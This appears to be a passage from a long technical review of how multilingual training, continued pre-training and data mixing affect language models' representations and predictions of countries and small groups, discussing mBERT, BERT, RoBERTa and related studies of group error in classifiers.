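The test shows that multilingual training, as Google practised it in 2018, left clear differences between regions. Switching to mBERT did not give African and North American names equally varied representations. This supports a modest reading of the paper's conclusion, that adding whatever text is available in other languages is not an easy remedy. It does not show that extra text has no effect, let alone that extra text *about* under-represented countries would fail. The same researchers later got BERT to fill in the names of twenty countries more accurately by training it further on sentences that mention those countries.

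A controlled experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would train several models from scratch with the same number of layers and the same vocabulary, in which every single-word country name has its own token. Every model would see the same English text the same number of times. The models would differ only in the additional text they see, which would be equal in length for each model and mixed in throughout training.

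| Model | Added training text | Effect to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated text | Further passes through the original text | None (baseline for longer training) |
| Same mixture | New English text with the original balance of countries | More text |
| Other languages | Text in many languages, weighted as in mBERT | Multilingual text |
| Other languages, wide | The same multilingual text, in a model with wider layers | Room for the extra languages |
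| Chosen countries | New English text about rarely mentioned countries | More mentions of those countries |

The baseline is necessary because a model that gets more text also trains for longer, and longer training alone could change its embeddings. If the "same mixture" model showed smaller regional differences than the baseline, quantity alone would help. If the "other languages" model did worse than the baseline but its wide version did not, the problem in mBERT would probably be too little capacity, not the added text. Zhou and colleagues' explanation predicts that adding other languages would bring little improvement even in the wide model, at least if text in those languages has the same imbalance between countries as English text. Researchers would need to check this by counting how often the text in each language mentions each country.

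They would also have to train each model several times, standardise the embeddings, and then measure the names in identical sentences. Human ratings of the similarity between countries would help too, because without them the experiment could show that names had moved apart but not that their similarities had become more accurate.

Such an experiment would have been expensive in 2018, but many university groups can now afford it. *mmBERT* (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which researchers trained a model equivalent to BERT in under 24 hours. Chan and colleagues have already trained small models from scratch with balanced mentions of countries, and showed that the approach works for questions about which country is larger.

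### Word frequency and mBERT's other languages

The country test covered only English names, but word frequency also influences mBERT in other languages. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) plotted the embeddings of words from 500 Wikipedia sentences each in English, Spanish and Arabic in two dimensions, coloured by word frequency. In all three languages, words of similar frequency clustered together, so the added languages brought their own frequency patterns.

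In English BERT, rare words tend to lie far from the origin, but Rajaee and Pilehvar found them close to it in mBERT. This may be partly because they averaged the pieces of split words. Zhou and colleagues found that in BERT, embeddings of country names get shorter the more pieces one averages (r = −0.92). Rare words usually have more pieces, so averaging alone could draw them towards the origin.

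The study's title refers to isotropy, which means that embeddings point evenly in all directions. In an isotropic model, two random words would have a cosine similarity near 0. Rajaee and Pilehvar measured an average similarity of 0.34 in English BERT and between 0.24 and 0.27 in mBERT, depending on the language. Because this baseline is lower in mBERT, fewer countries would probably pass a similarity cut-off of 0.7 than in BERT, even if their relative positions were the same. Any comparison of these counts between the models would have to correct for this.

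Rajaee and Pilehvar also found that no single dimension dominates cosine similarity in mBERT, unlike in BERT. Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023) disagree in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*. In the eighth layer of mBERT, random pairs of sentences had an average similarity of 0.73, and two of the 768 dimensions contributed 0.55 of that. They used the cased version of mBERT, which distinguishes capital letters, and embeddings of whole sentences, whereas Rajaee and Pilehvar used the uncased version and individual words. Similarity was much less concentrated in the last layer, where the largest dimension contributed only 0.03. The country study averaged the last four layers, so it is unclear how much this concentration affects its results.

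The same researchers compared languages in the last layer. Random English sentences had an average similarity of 0.49, Spanish ones 0.56 and Swahili ones 0.69. Similarity tended to be higher in languages with less training text, with some exceptions. Arabic scored higher than Turkish (0.65 against 0.60) despite having twice as much text, and Sundanese scored lower than Swahili despite having less. Hämmerl and colleagues suggest that the script, text quality or the way words are split into tokens may explain these exceptions.

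The frequency pattern can be reduced without new text. Rajaee and Pilehvar sorted the embeddings into seven clusters, found the twelve directions along which each cluster varied most, and removed them. In the plots, words were then grouped less clearly by frequency. The embeddings' correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity also rose, from 0.61 to 0.72 in English, from 0.64 to 0.71 in Spanish and from 0.52 to 0.64 in Arabic.

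This suggests that some of what looks like missing knowledge in mBERT comes from how its embeddings are arranged. However, the researchers judged that the frequency pattern had faded by looking at plots, and the better match with human ratings could have other causes, because the removed directions may contain more than frequency information. The correction also has to be fitted to each language. When the researchers reused the directions they had found in English, the Arabic correlation rose only to 0.53 and the Spanish one to 0.66. They did not test country names. The method might reveal differences between Uganda and Kenya that mBERT has learned but that stronger patterns obscure, though it cannot add differences the model never learned.

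More training does not seem to remove the influence of word frequency either. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) tracked language models' vocabulary embeddings and found that frequency affected their arrangement throughout training. The study could not fully separate frequency from the other word properties it examined, such as grammatical function.

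### Newer multilingual models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the country test on a newer multilingual encoder (a model that, like BERT, produces embeddings instead of text). The method would not work unchanged on XLM-R because its similarities, like those of the Qwen models, are too high for a cut-off of 0.7. Rajaee and Pilehvar found that random words in XLM-R have an average cosine similarity of 0.95 or 0.96 in all six languages they examined, with a single dimension contributing nearly nine-tenths of it.

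The closest later evidence comes from other kinds of tests. Godey and colleagues predicted the coordinates of places from language models' embeddings of the place names. XLM-R did worse than comparable models, even though they expected its corpus to be more geographically diverse. The multilingual mGPT models also did slightly worse than English-based Pythia models of the same size. These results are consistent with the idea that languages compete for capacity within a multilingual model, but they concern overall accuracy. The researchers compared errors between continents only for the Pythia models, so the comparison does not show whether multilingual training narrows or widens regional gaps.

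Godey and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Faisal and Anastasopoulos that is closer to the original question. It compared single-language and multilingual models of various sizes and found that all of them represented the geography of Global North countries more accurately than that of other countries.

Newer models' representations of countries also appear to vary with the countries' wealth. Libovický (2023), in *Is a Prestigious Job the same as a Prestigious Country?*, tested four multilingual models that embed whole sentences. He put the names of 40 European countries into sentences meaning "They come from [country]", in 13 languages, and looked for the direction in which the embeddings varied most. In three of the models, that direction separated Eastern from Western Europe in every language, and in the fourth it did so in 11 of the 13. Countries' positions along it correlated with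 GDP at between 0.47 and 0.79, depending on the model.

Although these models covered many languages, a country's position in them was still closely tied to its wealth. But Libovický did not measure whether poorer countries were harder to tell apart, and a division between East and West may reflect real history as much as distortion. All the countries were European, so the results provide no evidence about Africa or South America. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2023), which studied a different kind of name, found that multilingual encoders generally separated Arab names from Western ones less clearly than Arabic-only models did, with XLM-R the worst.

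mBERT itself is now mainly of historical interest. Marone and colleagues note that researchers generally no longer use it, because XLM-R works better. Their own model, mmBERT, covers more than 1,800 languages and trained on about 3 trillion tokens. Its developers lowered the smoothing exponent in stages, from 0.7 to 0.5 and then 0.3, while adding smaller languages. For two languages whose amounts of text differ by 1,000 to 1, this reduces the ratio in training from 126 to 1 to about 32 to 1, and finally to 8 to 1. mmBERT would be a natural candidate for a new country test, especially since its training data is public and researchers could count how often each country appears. The benchmarks its developers reported cover classification, question answering and search, but not differences between countries.

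## Predicting country names, and extra training on twenty countries

Similarity tests do not show whether a model can produce a country's name when a sentence calls for it. In 2022 Zhou and colleagues tested this with masked-word prediction. For each of the 134 countries whose names are single tokens in BERT, they drew 100 random Wikipedia sentences that mention the country, hid the name, and checked whether the model filled it in correctly. They ran the test on BERT, mBERT and RoBERTa, an English-only model trained on over 160 GB of text. (They describe this as 160 GB more than BERT had, but it is RoBERTa's total and includes BERT's corpus.)

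| Countries by GDP | BERT | mBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter | 26% | 15% | 14% |
| Second quarter | 26% | 18% | 22% |
| Third quarter | 32% | 22% | 26% |
| Richest quarter | 42% | 29% | 39% |
| Gap between richest and poorest | 16 points | 14 points | 25 points |
| Ratio of richest to poorest | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

Whether mBERT is more equal than BERT depends on the measure. The gap in correct answers between the richest and poorest quarters is two points smaller in mBERT, but the ratio is larger. mBERT got fewer names right in every quarter, and a gap in points tends to shrink when all scores fall (a model that was always wrong would have no gap). mBERT got 42% fewer names right than BERT for the poorest quarter and 31% fewer for the richest. Judged by errors, mBERT looks slightly more equal. BERT is wrong 1.28 times as often for the poorest quarter as for the richest,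 and mBERT 1.20 times.

The ratio of correct answers seems more informative here because rounding cannot explain its rise. The published figures are whole percentages, so both gaps could be 15 points. On any of these measures, mBERT was worse than BERT at naming poor countries in English.

RoBERTa's results are less equal than BERT's on all three measures, although it was trained on more text, all of it in English. This fits the view that more text of the usual kind does not help. But the comparison may favour BERT, because the test sentences came from Wikipedia, which made up most of BERT's corpus and only a small part of RoBERTa's. BERT had probably seen many of the test sentences about forty times during pre-training.

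### Default guesses

Each country was the right answer equally often, so any ten countries should have received about 7.5% of the guesses. The ten countries BERT guessed most often received 25%, and the ten it guessed least often received 2%. For "The poorest country in the world is ___", it predicted China, India and Brazil.

When several countries fit a sentence, BERT's training rewards it for guessing a frequently mentioned one. Part of the accuracy gap between rich and poor countries therefore comes from this bias rather than from missing facts.

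Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, showed how strong such habits are in the larger version of BERT. They tested it on facts such as people's birthplaces, using one dataset in which a few answers dominate and another in which all answers are equally common. The five most common correct answers covered 48% of the first dataset and 8% of the second. BERT's five most common predictions covered 58% and 52%, so its predictions were spread in much the same way on both. Its accuracy was 30% on the first dataset and 16% on the second. When the researchers also hid the person's name, leaving only "___ was born in ___", the distribution of BERT's predictions stayed similar for most types of fact.

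### Names that a model cannot fill in

All 134 names are whole tokens in BERT, so the splitting of names into pieces cannot explain BERT's own gap. The test left out the other 59 members of the United Nations because BERT cannot fill a single blank with their names. This probably makes BERT seem to treat countries more equally than it does, since names that it splits into four or more pieces average about 4,300 mentions in its training text, compared with 75,000 for whole names. Zhou and colleagues cite "The country producing the most cocoa is ___" as a question that BERT gets wrong, and give Ghana as the right answer. Côte d'Ivoire produces more, but BERT could not have given that answer.

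mBERT and RoBERTa have different vocabularies. If they split any of the 134 names, they would get those names wrong every time, and the paper does not report how many names this affects. Even a few would matter. If mBERT split five or six of the roughly 34 names in the poorest quarter and none in the richest, that alone would account for the rise in the ratio from 1.6 to 1.9. To explain the whole drop from 26% to 15%, it would have to split about 14 of them.

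*BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) reports that RoBERTa's tokenizer splits 88% of country names. This figure cannot apply to the 2022 test, where RoBERTa got about 25% of the sentences right on average. If 88% of the names were split, only about 23 would be whole, and RoBERTa could have got at most 17% right. The likely explanation is that RoBERTa's tokens include the space before a word, so a name can be whole inside a sentence but split when it stands alone.

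The *BEAR* test avoids the problem by inserting each possible answer into the sentence and comparing the probabilities of the complete sentences, so answers can have any number of tokens. All answers to a given type of question are also equally common. On this test BERT scored 18.4%, RoBERTa 16.4% and the multilingual XLM-R 11.4%, with 4.7% expected by chance. Splitting is therefore unlikely to be the only reason multilingual models of this size do worse in English. Among the larger versions, RoBERTa did slightly better than BERT (21.5% against 19.9%). The test covers many kinds of facts and does not compare rich and poor countries.

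### The twenty-country experiment

Zhou and colleagues then picked twenty countries at random, collected 1,000 Wikipedia sentences mentioning each one, and trained BERT further on these sentences for four passes. They tested it again with 100 sentences per country.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, the twenty countries | 31.75% | 44.55% |
| Accuracy, other countries | 31.56% | 28.89% |
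| Share of country guesses, the twenty | 17.6% | 44.4% |
| Share of country guesses, others | 82.4% | 55.6% |

The extra training raised accuracy by nearly 13 points for the twenty countries and lowered it by under 3 points for the others, but overall accuracy fell from 31.6% to 31.2% because there were many more of the others. If the test covered all 134 countries, with 100 sentences each, the model gained 256 correct answers for the twenty and lost 304 for the other 114.

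The change in the model's guesses was even larger. The twenty countries were the right answer in 20 of every 134 sentences, or 15%. BERT named them 1.2 times as often as it should have before the extra training, and three times as often afterward.

These guesses also became less reliable. If the model had always guessed a country, it would have named one of the twenty about 2,360 times before the extra training and been right 27% of the time. Afterwards, it would have named one of them about 5,950 times and been right 15% of the time. The real percentages are somewhat higher because the published shares leave out guesses that were not countries. But the retrained model would have had to fill nearly half of the blanks with something other than a country to still be right 27% of the time when it named one of the twenty.

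The training text explains the shift, because every sentence in it mentioned one of the twenty countries, while the other 114 appeared only incidentally. A hidden country name was therefore nearly always one of the twenty, and the model could lower its penalty by favouring them everywhere. For example, BERT might give Germany a 30% chance and Poland 20% as the birthplace of an actress. If the extra training merely doubles the weight of all twenty countries, which include Poland but not Germany, BERT will answer Poland without having learned anything about the actress. It will then be right about more Polish actresses and wrong about more German ones.

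BERT had also already trained on Wikipedia, so it had probably seen most of the sentences before. The experiment is more like upsampling (showing a model part of its data more often) than adding new information. The model may still have learned facts it didn't retain the first time, but the published figures don't measure how many.

The twenty countries, which included India, Poland, Iran and Egypt, were also not especially poor or rarely mentioned as a group. They average about 72,000 mentions each in text close to BERT's corpus, almost the same as the average for all 134 countries, and the model's accuracy on them before the extra training was also typical. A thousand sentences equal 0.2% of the mentions of India but nearly 8% of those of Uzbekistan, so the effect may have differed greatly between countries. Zhou and colleagues did not publish results for each one. Across all countries,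 accuracy rose from 26% to 28% in the poorest quarter and fell from 42% to 38% in the richest, so two-thirds of the narrowing of the gap came from worse results for rich countries.

### Separating knowledge from guessing

One way to separate the two explanations is to make the model choose only among the twenty countries. For a sentence *s*, one can compare two of them by calculating

$$\log\frac{P(\text{Uganda}\mid s)}{P(\text{Senegal}\mid s)}$$

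If the extra training had only multiplied the probabilities of all twenty countries by the same factor, this value would not change, and the model would be no better at choosing between Uganda and Senegal. If it chose correctly more often than before, it would have learned something that distinguishes the two countries.

Researchers could also reverse the shift by reducing the probabilities of all twenty countries by a common factor until the model guessed them 17.6% of the time again, and then measure accuracy. A shared preference for the twenty could not explain any remaining improvement over 31.75%. However, the training may have favoured some of the twenty more than others. It would therefore be better to correct for each name's default probability, measured in an uninformative sentence, as Cao and colleagues did by hiding the subject.

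*Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* shows that training can change how likely a model is to name a country without teaching it anything about that country. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model on phrases such as "I live in" to give each country a probability in line with the country's number of English speakers. They adjusted only the bias terms, which are constants added in the model's calculations. After five passes through the training data, the model underpredicted countries much less and became only slightly worse at predicting text in general.

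Changing a model's preference is an improvement when the preference is itself a distortion. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) found that light extra training helped most on tasks where a model's preference for common answers causes errors. In a counting task, the trained model no longer favoured common numbers. In the twenty-country experiment, however, the model started with nearly the right share of guesses for the twenty countries and ended with three times too many.

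### Does later continued pre-training add knowledge?

Continued pre-training can add regional knowledge to larger models. In *BertaQA*, Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 models before and after further training on Basque text, much of it news. They asked multiple-choice questions in English about Basque culture, such as which of three villages a famous pelota player was born in. The largest model's score rose from 49% to 63%, where guessing would average 33%. Often all three options are Basque, so a preference for Basque names would not help. Because the questions were in English, better Basque cannot directly explain the higher scores.

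The same model fell from 78% to 74% on questions of general interest. The trade-off was much worse for the smallest model, which gained only 6 points on Basque culture and lost 11 on general questions.

In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) compared several models with versions that had continued pre-training in Japanese. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters improved from 31% to 58% on one test of Japanese culture and from 28% to 66% on another. Its Japanese scores in mathematics and general knowledge rose by only about 7 points each, so better Japanese alone is unlikely to explain the cultural gains. A Japanese version of the larger Qwen2.5 model showed no clear improvement.

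Across the models, scores on Japanese culture rose roughly with the logarithm of the computing power spent on Japanese text. On that trend, each doubling of computing power raises the score by about the same amount, whether developers train a new model or continue training an existing one. The fit was loose, and different groups had built the models in different ways. Takase and Honda nevertheless conclude that learning about a culture takes no less computing power through continued pre-training than through training a new model.

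Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate local knowledge from skill in the local language. They measured the gap between a model's performance in the local language and in English, first on questions about local culture and then on questions that need no local knowledge. They used the difference between the two gaps as their measure of access to local knowledge. Two Greek models and one Polish model scored higher on this measure than the average general-purpose model, while a Persian model and an Arabic model scored slightly lower.

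Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the Persian and Arabic models mainly gained language skill. But a model's score on this measure does not change if it learns local facts that it can use equally well in both languages. The Basque results show that local knowledge can carry over into English, so the measure may miss some of what the models learned.

Some regional training adds no measurable knowledge. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) compared four models adapted for India with the models they were built on. On questions about Indian culture, three got worse and one improved, from 50% to 53%. There were only 46 questions, so two or three points is about one question, but the largest drop, from 57% to 45%, is harder to dismiss. The adapted models' answers to opinion questions did not lean towards Indian public opinion either. Agarwal and colleagues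 attribute this to a shortage of text grounded in Indian culture, especially for pre-training.

The choice of text also mattered for Québec French. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (November 2026), Khan, Khoury and Kosseim trained nine models on 30 million extra tokens of text and tested them on the meanings of Québec and standard French expressions. The two tests have the same format, so practice with the format should raise both scores. Training on forums, social media and transcribed speech raised the standard French scores of all nine models but lowered the Québec scores of eight. Training on literature, encyclopedia articles and news raised the Québec score of CroissantLLM, a small French-English model, from 27.5% to 35.7%, while its standard French score rose by only 2 points. This suggests that it learned something specific to Québec.

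Most of that gain came from literature. Removing the literary text while keeping the total amount the same lowered CroissantLLM's Québec score by 5.4 points, whereas doubling the amount of mixed text raised it by only 0.1. The two models with the highest initial scores on Québec expressions got slightly worse even with the best mixture. Khan and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, so their results may underestimate what stronger models could learn.

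CroissantLLM's score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from 56% to 38%, which Khan and colleagues describe as a decline in reading comprehension. Their scoring method averages performance on the "yes" and "no" answers, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 37.5% if "yes" were correct for 60% of the questions. CroissantLLM may therefore have started giving mostly one answer rather than lost the ability to read. When half of the extra training text was ordinary French, the score recovered to 50%, and the model kept its gain on Québec expressions. Mixing in sentences about the other 114 countries might similarly have helped in the twenty-country experiment, because training would have rewarded guessing the chosen twenty everywhere much less.

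## When data from other sources helps or harms a small group

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have developed a general account, missing from the BERT studies, of how much a small group gains from its own data and how much from other groups' data. It applies to classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories, such as X-rays with and without pneumonia. The groups are usually hospitals, age groups or ethnic groups, but a country such as Togo presents a similar problem in mBERT, because the text added to the model was probably mostly about other places.

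### A formula for a group's error

In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) proposed that a model's error on a group *g* is roughly

$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group, and $n$ is the number from all groups, including *g*. The coefficient $\sigma_g^2$ sets how much the error depends on the group's own data, and $\tau_g^2$ sets how much it depends on the total. The exponents *p* and *q* determine how fast these two parts shrink as the data grows. The last term, $\delta_g$, is the error that remains no matter how much data of the same kind one adds.

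Both amounts matter when estimating house prices, for example. If an extra room adds the same value in every city, sales from all cities help to estimate that value, but only sales in Lomé help to estimate how expensive Lomé is in general.

In an invented example, both coefficients are 1, both exponents are 0.5 and the floor is 0.05. A small group supplies 1,000 of 100,000 training examples, and one large group with the same coefficients supplies the rest. The small group's error is then 1/√1,000 + 1/√100,000 + 0.05, or about 8.5%.

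| Training data | Small group's examples | All examples | Small group's error | Large group's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000 | 100,000 | 8.48% | 5.63% |
| Ten times as much from the large group | 1,000 | 991,000 | 8.26% | 5.20% |
| Ten times as much from both | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 6.10% | 5.20% |
| Ten times as much from the small group | 10,000 | 109,000 | 6.30% | 5.62% |

Adding 891,000 examples from the large group lowers the small group's error by only 0.2 points and widens the gap between the groups. Adding 9,000 examples from the small group lowers its error by 2.2 points. Increasing both groups' data tenfold also narrows the gap, although the small group's share stays at 1%. In this formula, a group's error depends on how many examples it has, not on its share of the total.

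How general this lesson is depends on the coefficients. If $\sigma_g^2$ is zero, data from other groups is as good as the group's own. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets and found large differences among them. In classifying pictures of animals and vehicles, the amount of data from a group explained nearly all of the model's performance on that group. The total amount of data mattered more in predicting the ratings of book reviews.

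These estimates are too uncertain to plan data collection with much confidence. In one experiment, the researchers used pilot samples of 5,000 reviews each to estimate what share of 40,000 new reviews should come from one of two genres. Across ten pilot samples, the recommended share ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

The formula also gives the mixture that minimises the average error across the whole population. Each group's share of the data should be proportional to $(\gamma_g \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}$, where $\gamma_g$ is its share of the population. With equal coefficients and *p* = 0.5, a group that makes up 1% of the population should supply about 4.5% of the data. Over-representing small groups can therefore reduce the average error as well as their own. Google applied the same form of smoothing to mBERT's languages, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.67, but started from each language's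 share of text rather than its share of the population.

One thing the formula cannot describe is data that does harm, because its second term only ever shrinks as the total grows. Rolf and colleagues found such a case in a collection of skin images from several studies. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of harmless lesions. Leaving it out *raised* the model's AUC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance.)

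### Which errors more data can reduce

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the difference in error between two groups into three parts:

$$\text{gap} = |(N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1)|$$

- Noise (*N*) is the error that even the best possible model would make with the information it receives. Reducing it requires new kinds of information about each case.
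- Bias (*B*) is the error that remains when one averages the predictions of models trained on many different samples. It arises when a model is too simple to fit a group, and a more flexible model can reduce it.
- Variance (*V*) is the error that comes from happening to train on one sample and not another. More examples reduce it.

In the formula of Rolf and colleagues, noise and bias make up the floor, and variance is the part that shrinks.

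Chen and colleagues tested the effect of more training data on a model that used census data to predict whether people earned over $50,000. The model misclassified high-earning women as low earners more often than it did high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced this gap by 40%. With all the available data the gap was 6 percentage points, and the researchers estimated that unlimited data would leave about 4. The model misclassified low-earning men as high earners more often than low-earning women. That gap was 8 points, and the researchers estimated that more data would not change it.

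Among managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. The researchers suggested that more detailed job categories might help, which would add information about each person rather than add more people to the data.

Noise also limits how much extra text can improve accuracy in the BERT tests. If several countries fit a blank, no amount of training can reveal which one the writer chose. If Wikipedia's sentences about poorer countries contain fewer clues, part of the accuracy gap would remain even with perfect knowledge of those countries. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that a group with noisier outcomes needs more examples for the same reduction in error, so equal amounts of data do not guarantee equal accuracy.

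### Adding a second hospital

Chen and colleagues assumed that new examples come from the same source as the old ones, but often the only data available comes from elsewhere. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of adding data from another source, using four public collections of chest X-rays, each with 100,000 to 243,000 images. They trained models to detect a condition using images from one hospital system, then added images from a second and trained again. The twelve ordered pairs of collections and nine labels gave 108 comparisons.

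The researchers divided the test images into four groups, the diseased and healthy patients of each hospital, and recorded the accuracy for the group with the lowest score. Adding data from the second hospital lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 cases, or 43%, even though half of the groups came from that hospital. When they kept the total number of images constant, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of cases.

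If the extra data had no effect, chance alone would produce a decline about half the time, so these percentages are weak evidence of harm. The pattern of mistakes is more informative. In the American MIMIC collection, 6.8% of images show pneumonia, compared with 1.3% in the NIH collection. A model trained on both can do fairly well by recognising which hospital an image came from and guessing pneumonia more often for MIMIC. This cue is spurious because the hospital does not show whether a particular patient is ill. Relying on it improves accuracy for MIMIC patients with pneumonia and healthy NIH patients, but reduces it for healthy MIMIC patients and NIH patients with pneumonia. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 cases.

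The cue is easy to pick up. A classifier could tell with 99.6% accuracy which of two pairs of hospitals an X-ray came from, using a patch of 8 by 8 pixels at the centre of the image.

Some of the harm may have a simpler cause, since worst-group accuracy tended to fall most when a relatively small share of the added hospital's patients had the disease. A model trained on a larger share of healthy patients becomes less likely to diagnose the disease in anyone, even if it recognises the disease just as well. The twenty-country experiment had a similar problem, because training changed BERT's default guesses and perhaps also its knowledge.

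To remove the cue, the researchers discarded healthy images from the hospital with less disease until the two hospitals' disease rates matched. This improved results in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had done harm, and in 33 of those the two-hospital model then beat the single-hospital one. But in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital had helped, balancing made results worse, probably because it discarded useful images.

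### Choosing which data to add

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, examined a broader problem called distribution shift, in which the training data differs from the cases a model will face. If a hospital adds data from three others, each contributing as many records as it already has, its dataset becomes four times as large, but three-quarters of the records describe other hospitals' patients. The model improves only if the benefit of more data outweighs the harm from this mismatch.

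The researchers trained models to predict deaths in twelve American intensive-care units, using 1,500 patients from each. Adding records from hospital 443 improved predictions at hospital 243, raising the AUC by 0.08, but made them slightly worse at hospital 420, where the AUC fell by 0.01.

To predict which data would help, they trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart. The easier the records were to tell apart, the worse a model trained at one hospital tended to do at the other, but the correlation was only −0.30, which accounts for 9% of the variation. Choosing hospitals by this measure still worked in some cases. At hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Differences in the patients' age, sex and race did not significantly predict the results.

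At the same hospital, adding data from the three similar hospitals lowered accuracy for the worst-off group of patients from 75% to 50%. Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples explain the drop. About 96% of hospital 199's patients are white, so a test set of 400 would include only about seven Black patients. If the worst-off group was that small, the drop could come from wrong predictions for just two more patients.

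Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) focused on such groups in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*. Using the same twelve hospitals, they trained models on 1,000 patients, then added 1,000 more from each available source in turn. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst source.

| Patients | Best source | Median source | Worst source |
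|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| White | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| Other | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |

The typical effect was small, and the extremes probably exaggerate how much the choice of source matters. Even if all sources were equally useful, random variation would make one look best and another worst. At hospital 420, a test set of 400 would include about 18 Black patients, so a different result for one of them would change the group's accuracy by more than 5 points.

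Tan and colleagues found that increasing the share or number of patients from a group did not reliably improve accuracy for that group. This appears to contradict the formula, in which a group's own data always helps, but the formula assumes that new examples resemble the old ones. Black patients at another hospital may differ from those at the first in illness, treatment or record-keeping. The small test groups could also have hidden a modest benefit.

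Mean discrepancy was the measure that did track accuracy. It is the difference between the proportion of patients a model predicts will die and the proportion who do. Part of this link is arithmetic, because if a model predicts that 5% of patients will die and 10% do, at least 5% of its predictions must be wrong. Researchers also have to train the model and know the outcomes to calculate the discrepancy, so they cannot use it to identify good data in advance.

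The researchers also recommend calibration, which adjusts a model's predicted probabilities after training to match observed outcomes. They report that combining it with added data improved the worst results, but their figures support this only for white patients. With calibration, adding data from the worst source changed accuracy by +1.2 points for white patients, −5.9 for Black patients and −13.0 for others.

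### When a group's share matters

A larger share of the data may help some groups and not others, so it would be useful to know which. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) continued training already trained models on datasets of a fixed size, varying a group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They used handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin images and online comments.

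For some groups, such as older patients in the X-ray data, the group's share of the training data made no difference. At the other extreme, a model was almost 10% less accurate on skin images from one source if it had trained on none of them. Three common explanations did not predict these differences. Groups did not consistently benefit more if they had been rare in the original training data, if the model had done badly on them, or if some correct labels were much more common than others in the group.

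A better predictor was how differently the model represented examples from the two groups that had the same right answer. For example, a model that sorts red and green digits into odd and even can apply what it learns from red digits to green ones, because colour is irrelevant. But training on digits below five does not teach it that 8 is even. Accuracy on high and low digits therefore depended on their share of the data, while accuracy on red and green ones hardly did.

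Alloula and colleagues proved a version of this for models in which only the last layer changes. Let ε be the largest difference between the two groups in the probability that their representations fall in any given region, among cases with the same correct answer. Changing the mixture can alter a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. This guarantee is useful only when the groups are nearly indistinguishable. For high and low digits, the average separation was 0.17, so the bound would allow a change of at least 34 percentage points. For more separated groups, the evidence is a correlation, supported by a small experiment in which pushing the groups' representations together reduced the effect of their shares of the training data.

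By analogy, a country's share of the text should matter most for facts about that country. A model can learn English grammar from sentences about France and use it in sentences about Togo, just as it can ignore the colour of a digit, but it cannot learn Togo's population from sentences about France.

### From classifiers to language models

These results do not carry over directly to language models. The formula puts each example in a single group, but one article can discuss both Ghana and France. Also, a classifier usually learns one task, while a language model has to store a vast number of facts in a limited number of parameters.

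Dai and Zheng modelled this competition for space in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026). In their account, predicting different kinds of text requires the same basic skills, such as grammar, but different specialised knowledge. A model of fixed size learns what is most useful for predicting its training text, so adding more of one kind can crowd out knowledge of another. Rolf and colleagues' formula has no term for this effect.

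Competition can also make a group's share matter more than its number of examples. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the text, but about 80% of them when the share was 40%. A smaller model trained with a 20% share learned almost nothing even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

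In the worked example, adding data only from the large group cuts the small group's share from 1% to 0.1%. The formula predicts a slight improvement, but the biography experiments suggest that a language model of fixed size could stop learning the small group's facts. A larger model could offset this. Gu and colleagues found that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact falls slightly faster than model size grows, so a model ten times as large could learn facts about fourteen times as rare.

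Discarding half of the invented biographies even improved learning. Their total share of the training data stayed the same, so each remaining biography appeared twice as often, and the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy rose from near zero to 37%. For a rarely mentioned country, repeating a smaller set of important facts might therefore work better than adding many facts that each appear once. But the biographies consisted of random facts, which a model can only memorise. Real facts about a country are often related and vary in frequency, so the threshold for a country as a whole should be less abrupt.

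*ATLAS* (2025) gives a closer counterpart to the group-error formula for multilingual models. It predicts performance in a language from the amount of text in that language, in selected languages that may help it, and in all the others, weighting each of these separately by how much it contributes. But it divides text by language, so an English article about Togo counts only as English.

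## Text in languages with few resources

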